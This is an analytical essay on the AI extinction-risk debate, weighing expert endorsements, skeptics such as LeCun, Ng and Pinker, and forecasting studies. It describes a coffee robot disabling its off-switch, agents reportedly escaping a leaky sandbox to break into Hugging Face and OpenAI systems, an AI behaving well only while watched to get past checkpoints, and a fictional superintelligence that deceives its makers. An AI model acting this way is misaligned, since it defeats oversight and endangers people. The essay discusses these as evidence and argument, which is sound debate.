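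The number of endorsements matters less than how the endorsers reached their opinions. Using invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. An expert then endorses that claim. If the expert is three times as likely to endorse it when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 19. A similar endorsement from a second expert who reached the same view separately triples the odds again, to 9 to 19.

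| Who has spoken | Odds for and against | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One expert in favour | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two in favour, independently | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two in favour, but the second copied the first | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two in favour and one against, all independent | 3 to 19 | 14% |

The copied endorsement adds no evidence because the second expert would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true. The dissent in the last row is as strong evidence as either endorsement, so it cancels one of them.

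Ten independent endorsements of this strength would raise a person's estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 99.97%, and more than 350 people signed the CAIS statement. Hardly any signatories think extinction is certain, so the signatures must be much weaker evidence than this or depend heavily on one another, and probably both are true. If experts are only 1.2 times as likely to sign a mild statement when the danger is real as when it isn't, two independent signatures raise the estimate from 5% to only 7%.

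People can reasonably copy one another. Suppose an organiser asks twenty researchers, one after another, to sign a warning, and each has studied the question privately and imperfectly. The first two find the danger credible and sign. The third privately reached the opposite conclusion, but she sees two signatures and thinks two people's judgment is more reliable than hers alone, so she signs too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so the list has twenty names but reflects the private judgment of only two people.

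This is an informational cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein (1999) point out in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that joining one is not irrational. They distinguish it from a reputational cascade, in which people repeat what seems to be the accepted opinion to win approval, whatever they privately think. The two often reinforce each other. People also tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition makes a danger seem more plausible and leads to further repetition. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade. They describe activists who try to start one, and the Center for AI Safety, with its list of famous signatories, fits that description fairly well.

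That need not be a criticism. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss long-neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights as well as McCarthyism. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. If the CAIS statement set off a cascade, fewer of the endorsements count as evidence, but the danger is no less likely than it was before anyone signed.

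The silence before 2023 may also have been a cascade. If most researchers took their colleagues' silence as reassurance, as Krueger did, then few of the thousands who seemed unworried had judged the risk independently. A skeptic who discounts the signatures as a cascade has to discount the earlier consensus too. Surveys are less prone to this problem than signed lists because respondents don't see one another's answers, though the same news coverage can still influence them.

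Someone who knowingly disagrees with a crowd is at least not copying it. Ng's letter *Existential Risk?* (2023) responded to the CAIS statement by saying that he really respected some of the signatories but did not understand their concern. His dissent is therefore probably stronger evidence than the three-hundredth signature. However, Kuran and Sunstein also describe local cascades, which are confined to one circle of people, so skeptics may be copying other skeptics.

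Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements are only partly independent. The two became worried for partly different reasons, but one of Hinton's arguments also impressed Bengio. Suppose, again for illustration, that Hinton's endorsement triples the odds and Bengio's then raises them by half. A person who started at 5% would move to 19%. If LeCun's dissent is independent and as weighty as Hinton's endorsement, it brings the figure down to 7%. But someone who thinks LeCun would have dissented whatever the truth was stays at 19%.

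The answer also depends heavily on the probability a person starts with. A skeptic who starts at one in a thousand and accepts two fully independent endorsements, each of which triples the odds, still ends up just below 1%. Whether the skeptic is justified in starting so low depends on his arguments, though Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify a starting figure for this risk.

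## What do the leading skeptics argue, and how have they been answered?

Whether a skeptic may start from one in a thousand depends on his arguments about AI itself. The best-known arguments come from LeCun, Ng and the psychologist Steven Pinker. LeCun defended his before a voting audience at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the CAIS statement. Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

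During the debate, support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience to 64%, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won. It's hard to learn much from this result, because the shift was small and the motion gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have voted either way.

### Language models and world models

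LeCun's best-known argument is that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, lack a world model. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave that lets an animal or a person predict the result of an action before trying it. Engineers train language models mainly by having them predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than there is in all the text used to train such a model. Most of what the child learns this way is too obvious for anyone to write down.

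He also had a mathematical reason for doubt. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token carries a probability *e* of a mistake from which the answer cannot recover. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded in lectures in 2023 that nobody could make language models reliable in long answers without redesigning them.

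The formula is correct if the mistakes are independent and permanent. But people writing long proofs make many mistakes and go back to fix them, and AI systems have learned to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a single uncorrected mistake would invalidate it. If the report is right, errors cannot be accumulating as LeCun described.

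LeCun could fairly reply that the model relies partly on Lean, which rejects bad steps until the model finds good ones. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports LeCun's claims in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, and that it is not clever enough to control humanity. But software is a very large exception, because an AI would improve itself by writing better programs and would need few other skills to break into other people's computers.

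Some of LeCun's more specific predictions have fared badly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore not learn it. Just over a year later, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman (2026) builds a general argument from this kind of failure. He asks readers to imagine one group of experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong for over a decade, and another who say insane things and have been right for just as long. He used to listen to the first group, and laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". But the first group is made up of people who called AI a con or a bubble. LeCun doesn't fit that description, because he has spent his career building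 AI and thinks it will eventually surpass people. The second group has a good record of predicting how fast AI would improve, but nobody yet has a record of predicting whether it will kill us. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, good short-term forecasters did not differ clearly from bad ones in their forecasts of extinction.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, it follows only that language models will not take over. His company in Paris, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models, and he said in Seoul that robots will need a completely new kind of AI to predict what comes next and do things nobody trained them to do. If he succeeds, his machines will have the abilities whose absence from language models was supposed to reassure us. His argument, like Ng's about Mars, is therefore about timing, and he needs another to show that the machines he hopes to build would be safe.

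### The wish to dominate

LeCun argues that intelligent machines will not want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because evolution gave humans both. They reasoned that machines, unlike our ancestors, never had to compete for food, mates and rank, so a machine will have such a drive only if somebody builds it in. Pinker holds the same view and has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

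One reader who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* counted two of Pinker's books among the best he had ever read, but was sad that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) says these intermediate goals include staying switched on, acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's goals unchanged. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, observes that none of this requires a machine to become conscious or wish to dominate anyone, only to be competent and have a goal.

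Stuart Russell put the point to LeCun in a 2019 public Facebook exchange that included Bengio. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.98 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch first. The robot therefore maximizes its expected reward by disabling the switch, even though it has no survival instinct.

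LeCun did not think this would worry a competent designer, who could give the robot other objectives that outweigh the coffee and correct it if it misbehaved. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for touching the switch would be enough, because tampering would then earn 0.95 and the robot would leave the switch alone.

But the penalty covers only the switch. The robot might do better still by locking the door or persuading its owner to go out for an hour, and the designer has to anticipate each of these tactics. Swoboda and colleagues compare this difficulty to that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food. LeCun is right that people can fix a coffee robot after it misbehaves, but his optimism is harder to extend to a machine that is better than its designers at finding loopholes.

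However, instrumental convergence implies only that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, not that a real machine will seek it. Power would be useful to most people too, and many don't seek it. Russell's robot compares every available plan and chooses the one with the highest score, but a chatbot trained on human writing and then on people's ratings of its answers may not pursue any one goal so relentlessly. The more companies train AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to succeed by whatever works, the more those agents resemble Russell's robot.

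### Aircraft and leaky sandboxes

In July 2026, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, a large number of such agents escaped from a training environment in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They found ways to communicate that OpenAI had not anticipated, and broke into both Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and tools, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told the company.

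In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about incidents like this one and did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports him saying that the companies had put the agents in sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep a program from reaching the outside world), but that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He said that the incidents were totally preventable, that many laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, and that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

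LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they broke in as a means to complete their task. If they were only trying to do what they were asked, then systems without any wish to dominate can still do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, as Russell said about the coffee robot. LeCun's account is an argument against the view that the agents were malicious, but most people who believe in AI extinction risk do not hold that view. Singal notes that they have argued for years that a machine does not need malice to kill us.

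LeCun's confidence comes from his view of engineering. People built jet engines without waiting for a proof that they were safe, then tested them and fixed what broke, and flying became very safe. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over us. Companies can also train a language model further so that it does not give dangerous answers.

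Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the comparison with aircraft fails in the most important respect. After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage, and other people go on flying. A machine that is much more capable than its makers and turns against them may leave nobody to investigate. Engineers can practise on weaker machines first, but they cannot learn from those what a machine will do once it is strong enough to defeat people. A clever machine might also behave well while people can still stop it.

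LeCun's point about gradual progress is a good reply to part of this. If AI gets a little more dangerous each year, small disasters should come before large ones and show people what to fix. The 2026 incident fits this pattern quite well. The damage was limited, Hugging Face noticed, and OpenAI later held back a new model on safety grounds. Mowshowitz reported that by the end of November OpenAI had released newer versions of its models. People who trust iteration can take this as evidence that the company was learning from its mistakes, while those who don't can point out that it was competing again within two months.

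Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people would have many chances to notice the danger and step in before extinction. Suppose there are five checkpoints, and at each one people have a 90% chance of catching a dangerous machine. If the checks are independent, the machine gets past all five only once in 100,000 attempts. But if a trick that gets it past one check also gets it past the rest, such as behaving well whenever it is being watched, it may get through one time in ten. The number of checkpoints therefore matters much less than whether the same trick can defeat them all.

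In July, OpenAI's internal checks failed and an outside company caught the problem. This is some evidence that the checks are independent of each other, but it is less encouraging about how good each one is. LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the failures people survive will resemble the one they would not survive. Aviation can't settle this, because an AI system might have a reason to pass its inspection and an aircraft does not.

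LeCun's complaint about bad oversight is also close to what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, the claim that the danger comes from people rather than machines. Careless or malicious people would probably play a part in any catastrophe. But Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as one of the two main pathways to extinction, along with machines that pursue goals of their own. Human fault is not obviously a reason to worry less, since more powerful machines could let people do more harm.

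### The missing route to extinction

In *Existential Risk?*, his letter of June 2023, Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted other risks, including bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentrated power, but thought the benefits to health, education and road safety outweighed them. The fears reminded him of earlier panics, when people worried that elevators would cause brain fever and called the car "the devil wagon". He acknowledged that this time prominent scientists were among those afraid.

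He also cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who said that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the views of the loud people who talk about existential risk. Manning is right if he meant that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but surveys contradict the claim that most of them dismiss the risk.

Ng then said he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who might explain the danger and report what he learned. Within days he had discussed it with Hinton. They said publicly that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done, and that they both thought AI models understand the world. In December 2023, Ng wrote that he had found the arguments that AI could cause human extinction vague, and that they amounted to the claim that it could happen.

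By then he had also run an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 access to a function presented to the model as a way to start a global nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans were their main cause. He tried many versions of the instruction, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change instead.

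The result refutes the crudest version of the paperclip story, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everyone into paperclips because it doesn't understand that nobody wants this. GPT-4 evidently had enough common sense to recognize that nuclear war was not an acceptable climate policy. But the experiment tested one 2023 model on a single, obviously monstrous choice. Believers worry more about machines that reach a harmful end through many harmless-looking steps, and about machines that understand what people don't want but do it anyway.

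Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, goes further than Ng. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people have learned about from films, and thinks it about as worrying as the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow. He considers biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, real existential risks. But these dangers partly overlap with AI. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. They think similar methods could produce worse pathogens. Killing everyone would still be far harder than killing a great many people, and anyone who argues that AI-assisted terrorism could cause extinction has to explain how the attackers would reach the last survivors.

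Skeptics also object when believers do give details. In 2023, Pinker accused believers of starting with a couple of assumptions and then "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already set out such a chain of assumptions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, giving each step a probability, given that the earlier steps happen.

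| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity for good | 40% |
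| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These six probabilities multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Pinker is right that long chains are fragile. A skeptic who halves all six figures arrives at 0.08%, or about one in 1,250, without calling any step absurd. But a believer who gives every step a 90% probability arrives at 53%. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and if there are several, the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

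Many believers think it is a mistake to demand a specific route to extinction. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, because predicting them would take a grandmaster's skill. The analogy is fair up to a point, but the beginner knows that grandmasters have beaten thousands of players like him at the same game. No machine has a record of defeating humanity, and outside chess, people own the power stations that machines depend on.

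Ng's letter also relies on critics who think talk of extinction is a distraction, including the linguist Emily Bender. Swoboda and colleagues give this Distraction Argument its most careful treatment. They break it into four claims about what discussing extinction does: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist.

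They find little support for the first effect. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings caused this, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics and campaigners with no shares to sell. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is not disinterested, though the 2023 figures on searches and funding support the same conclusion. In any case, the argument is about where attention should go, and a real danger can still distract people from another one.

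Swoboda and colleagues also noticed that skeptics have made their case mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, while believers have written books and long academic papers. Hardly any scholarly works systematically develop a case against existential risk. The skeptics may still be right, but readers often have to reconstruct their arguments before judging them.

### Pinker and Alexander

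The longest public exchange between a skeptic and a believer was between Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026. The two had disagreed since at least 2022, when they joined a long email discussion about GPT-3. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

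On 20 September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate anywhere, at any time.

Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He thought formal debates reduced a complex issue to two sides and rewarded clever insults. He had taken part in only one, also a Munk Debate, and though his side won, one of his opponents opened by calling his hair effeminate. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

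Pinker's letter made four arguments. He objected that believers treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull people, clever people and finally an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also argued that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a will to dominate. An account of the letter on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, adds that the paperclip story presupposes a machine that obsessively pursues a single goal. Pinker instead proposed careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but thought that talk of doom did nothing to prevent them.

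He also conceded that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become, and that he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the circles that had warned about it. In *Enlightenment Now*, he had ridiculed the idea that people would be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it. The second concession is more damaging because it somewhat weakens this argument, which relies on engineers being careful.

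Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but explained that he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He then addressed the four arguments in order. He answered the first by saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will at some point surpass people. He said he needed nothing more philosophical than that.

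Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do it easily, and by Alexander's account an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* (2023) records that in February 2023 Pinker had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. ChatGPT replied that nobody had specified this. Pinker took this as a sign that it did not grasp that people live continuously and stay dead once they die. He had opened his introductory psychology course with such failures for 25 years, and had been terrified that this part of the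 lecture would be obsolete.

Alexander is right that these examples aged badly and that Pinker concluded too much from them. But he oversimplifies Pinker's position. In the same interview, Pinker called ChatGPT impressive and admitted he would not have guessed what such a system could do. The remark Alexander quotes against him, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", is also a weaker claim than a prediction that AI would stop improving.

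Pinker's deeper objection is that "general intelligence" is as incoherent as a "general machine". Alexander answered that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and that researchers have found something similar in rats, other primates and birds. He argues that the same holds across generations of AI, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, had suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* may have misled people into imagining a single scale running from animals to people to machines.

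I think the evidence on AI models settles only half of the dispute. It shows that abilities rise together, so Pinker cannot assume that a machine superb at mathematics will stay helpless at everything else. But it doesn't answer his point that knowledge takes observation and experiment. A brilliant machine would still have to wait for cells to grow in a dish. That would slow it down, perhaps by a lot, but people need the same experiments and think more slowly, so the delay doesn't show that people would stay in control.

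Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved how to control it, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills people with biological weapons in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He also notes that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year the forecasters had considered most likely when they published, though their median dates were somewhat later.

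Believers are open to criticism whether they are vague or specific. Ng complained that their arguments were too vague, but when Alexander and his colleagues included drones in their scenario, Pinker ridiculed the drones. Any story so detailed is almost certain to be wrong in its details, as its writers would surely admit. Other stories of the same kind could still be right, but this is a reason not to treat *AI 2027* as evidence that extinction is likely.

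Pinker dismissed such probabilities as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Writing satirically in Rand's voice, Robbins also makes the serious point that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. She places their disagreement in what kind of thing the machine is. If she is right, Pinker sees real dangers in AI, even though he rejects extinction as firmly as anyone.

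### Why Hinton and Bengio would be wrong

All these arguments are about AI. A skeptic could also try to explain how Hinton and Bengio, who know the same facts, came to be mistaken, but LeCun, Ng and Pinker have said much less about this.

LeCun told Fortune that followers of effective altruism inside the laboratories suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions, and he called Dario Amodei "deluded". Whether or not this is true of Anthropic, it does not fit Hinton or Bengio, who became worried after decades in the field because of what they saw the machines do. LeCun's technical argument fits them better. If he is right that language models understand very little, his old colleagues may both have mistaken fluency for understanding. That explanation has become harder to believe as the models have improved.

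In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng tried to explain why people believe in AI doom. He mentions entrepreneurs who use the supposed dangers to attract investors, and companies that want governments to burden their competitors. Neither motive plausibly applies to a retired professor or an academic who has called for restraint in his own field. Ng also can't accept the explanation that LeCun's argument suggests, because he agrees with Hinton that AI models understand the world.

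Pinker blames belief in AI extinction risk on a "bad epistemic habit" that he also sees in parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, where people reason from a few assumptions to extravagant conclusions. This may describe some of the people who worried about AI before 2012, when there was little to go on besides abstract reasoning, but it doesn't fit Bengio, who heard that reasoning in 2019, found nothing wrong with it, and carried on with his work as before until ChatGPT appeared.

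According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks most people in AI who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. This explanation would cover both men. Hinton is not an expert on pathogens, power grids or armies, so this is a more specific form of Cowen's objection. Marcus does not dismiss the danger on these grounds. He thought Jacob Coxon had exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories plausible.

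## Do skeptics now owe the justification once demanded of believers?

LeCun, Ng and Pinker have explained at length why they don't expect AI to end humanity, but have said little about how Hinton and Bengio came to fear that it might. This is a failing only if they owe such an explanation. The argument that they do takes a demand that skeptics used to make of believers and turns it around:

1. Anyone who departs from expert opinion owes an account of why the experts are mistaken.
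2. Before 2023, believers departed from expert opinion on AI, and skeptics held them to this duty.
3. Expert opinion has since moved, so skeptics are now the ones who depart from it.
4. Skeptics therefore owe an account of why the experts are mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the rule about experts and the claim that their opinion has moved alone. The history in the second premise matters because it makes the rule hard for some skeptics to reject. Someone who told believers in 2015 to explain why Ng and LeCun weren't worried can hardly dismiss expert opinion now. Skeptics who never argued that way can still reject the rule, as Yudkowsky did, though he was a believer.

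The claim that expert opinion has moved needs qualifying. Most AI researchers who answer surveys don't put the risk at zero, but about half put it below 10%. A skeptic who says 3% disagrees with Hinton but is still within the normal range of opinion in the field, so the argument applies mainly to people who dismiss the risk. The median researcher already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in 2016, so if someone who puts the risk near zero owes an explanation today, he probably owed one then.

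An appeal to expert opinion also depends on who the experts are. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* pointed out that most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, and that nobody should report this as the opinion of philosophers. People who already believe in God are more likely to choose the subject. AI safety has the same problem, so the appeal has to rely on AI researchers in general, or on people like Bengio who came to the subject late and reluctantly.

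Cal Newport, a computer scientist and podcaster, has offered the kind of account now asked of skeptics. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes a New York Times column in which Newport attributed the apocalyptic talk of some AI leaders to the rationalist movement, whose members have always talked about AI that way, rather than to any evidence the rest of us lack. Singal classes this as "The Weirdo Argument" and rightly replies that believers' oddness is no reason to discount their claims. But Newport has a stronger point, because if people would have given the same warning whatever the evidence, we learn nothing from it. His account doesn't cover Hinton and Bengio, however, who for decades gave no such warning.

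### Which claim is extraordinary?

A skeptic may reply that the burden never moved, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Humanity has never gone extinct, so on this view anyone who says it might do so this century has to prove it, however many professors agree. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which summarizes a study of believers and skeptics, listed other things that have never existed: a machine as generally capable as a person, a cheap and easily copied technology that could kill more than a million people, and a supply chain that runs from end to end without human help. The reader argued that believers carry the burden because they predict a break with all of this.

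Whether a prediction breaks with precedent depends on which precedents one picks. Humans have a long record of survival, but for tens of thousands of years they have had no more intelligent rival. The large mammals of most continents also had a long record of survival until people arrived, and then many of them died out, though a changing climate probably contributed in places. Judged by those cases, survival alongside a more intelligent species is the outcome that needs explaining. But this comparison is loaded too, because humans, unlike AI systems, were not designed to be useful to the species they lived alongside. A skeptic can instead cite earlier machines that frightened people but turned out to be manageable. Choosing among these precedents already requires a view of what a superhuman machine would be like, which is what the two sides disagree about.

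The record has a second problem, which philosophers call an observer selection effect. Only species that survive can study their own history. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets. On half of them, natural disasters almost never end a civilisation. On the other half, they end nine in ten before anyone writes a history. Every historian will find an unbroken record of survival, including those on the fifty or so dangerous planets where civilisation survived.

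The record is still some evidence of safety, though. About 500 of the surviving civilisations are on safe planets, so a historian who knows the set-up should think it ten times as likely that hers is one of them. Philosophers disagree about whether she may reason this way if hers is the only planet. In a 2019 paper on the background rate of human extinction, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded from 200,000 years of survival that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000, or about 0.7% a century. They thought selection effects unlikely to change this much, but added that no similar guarantee covers dangers our ancestors never faced.

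Believers don't need the selection effect, which is the weaker of the two replies. Even taken at face value, humanity's 200,000 years without extinction is evidence about the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, and it doesn't settle which side's claim about AI is extraordinary.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven believers

In April and May 2023, while Hinton was leaving Google, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to find out why they disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. They called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

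The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven believers, whom the institute called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists expected to put it above 10%. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so their answers can't show what experts typically think.

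The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. As in the 2022 tournament, permanent rule by machines over living humans would not have counted.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. The skeptics had to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median believer 31.

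| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Believers | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions caused little of even this small change in estimates. Six believers lowered theirs, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in opinion "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was presumably the CAIS statement, which came out the day before the project ended. If so, the warning about extinction helped lower at least one believer's estimate, which is reasonable, since people are more likely to prevent a disaster they take seriously.

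Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the remaining disagreement persisted. When asked at the end for the other side's best arguments, both groups gave lists that closely matched what the other side had written for itself. They also couldn't find a near-term event that would resolve much of the disagreement. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median believer gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups' risk estimates by only 1.2 points. One skeptic, given the alias Flint in the report, would have raised their risk estimate from 1.1% to 1.3% if METR found such a system.

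Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, so each expected the other to prove its case. The skeptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone after humanity had lasted hundreds of thousands of years. For the believers, the extraordinary claim was that people would go on living beside machines smarter than themselves.

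The two groups used the same argument in opposite directions. Skeptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while believers said many things would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five and about 97% if survival does. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because of which outcome one assumes will happen unless something intervenes.

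Readers of the institute's summary drew more partisan conclusions. One argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to persuade clever people with a record of good predictions, it is almost certainly not good enough. This reader would have taken a different view if the superforecasters' estimates had risen to even 1% or 2%. This is a fair use of the result, but it has limits. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions that resolve within two years. Several of the believers also had good records on short-term questions, and the skeptics' arguments had not persuaded them.

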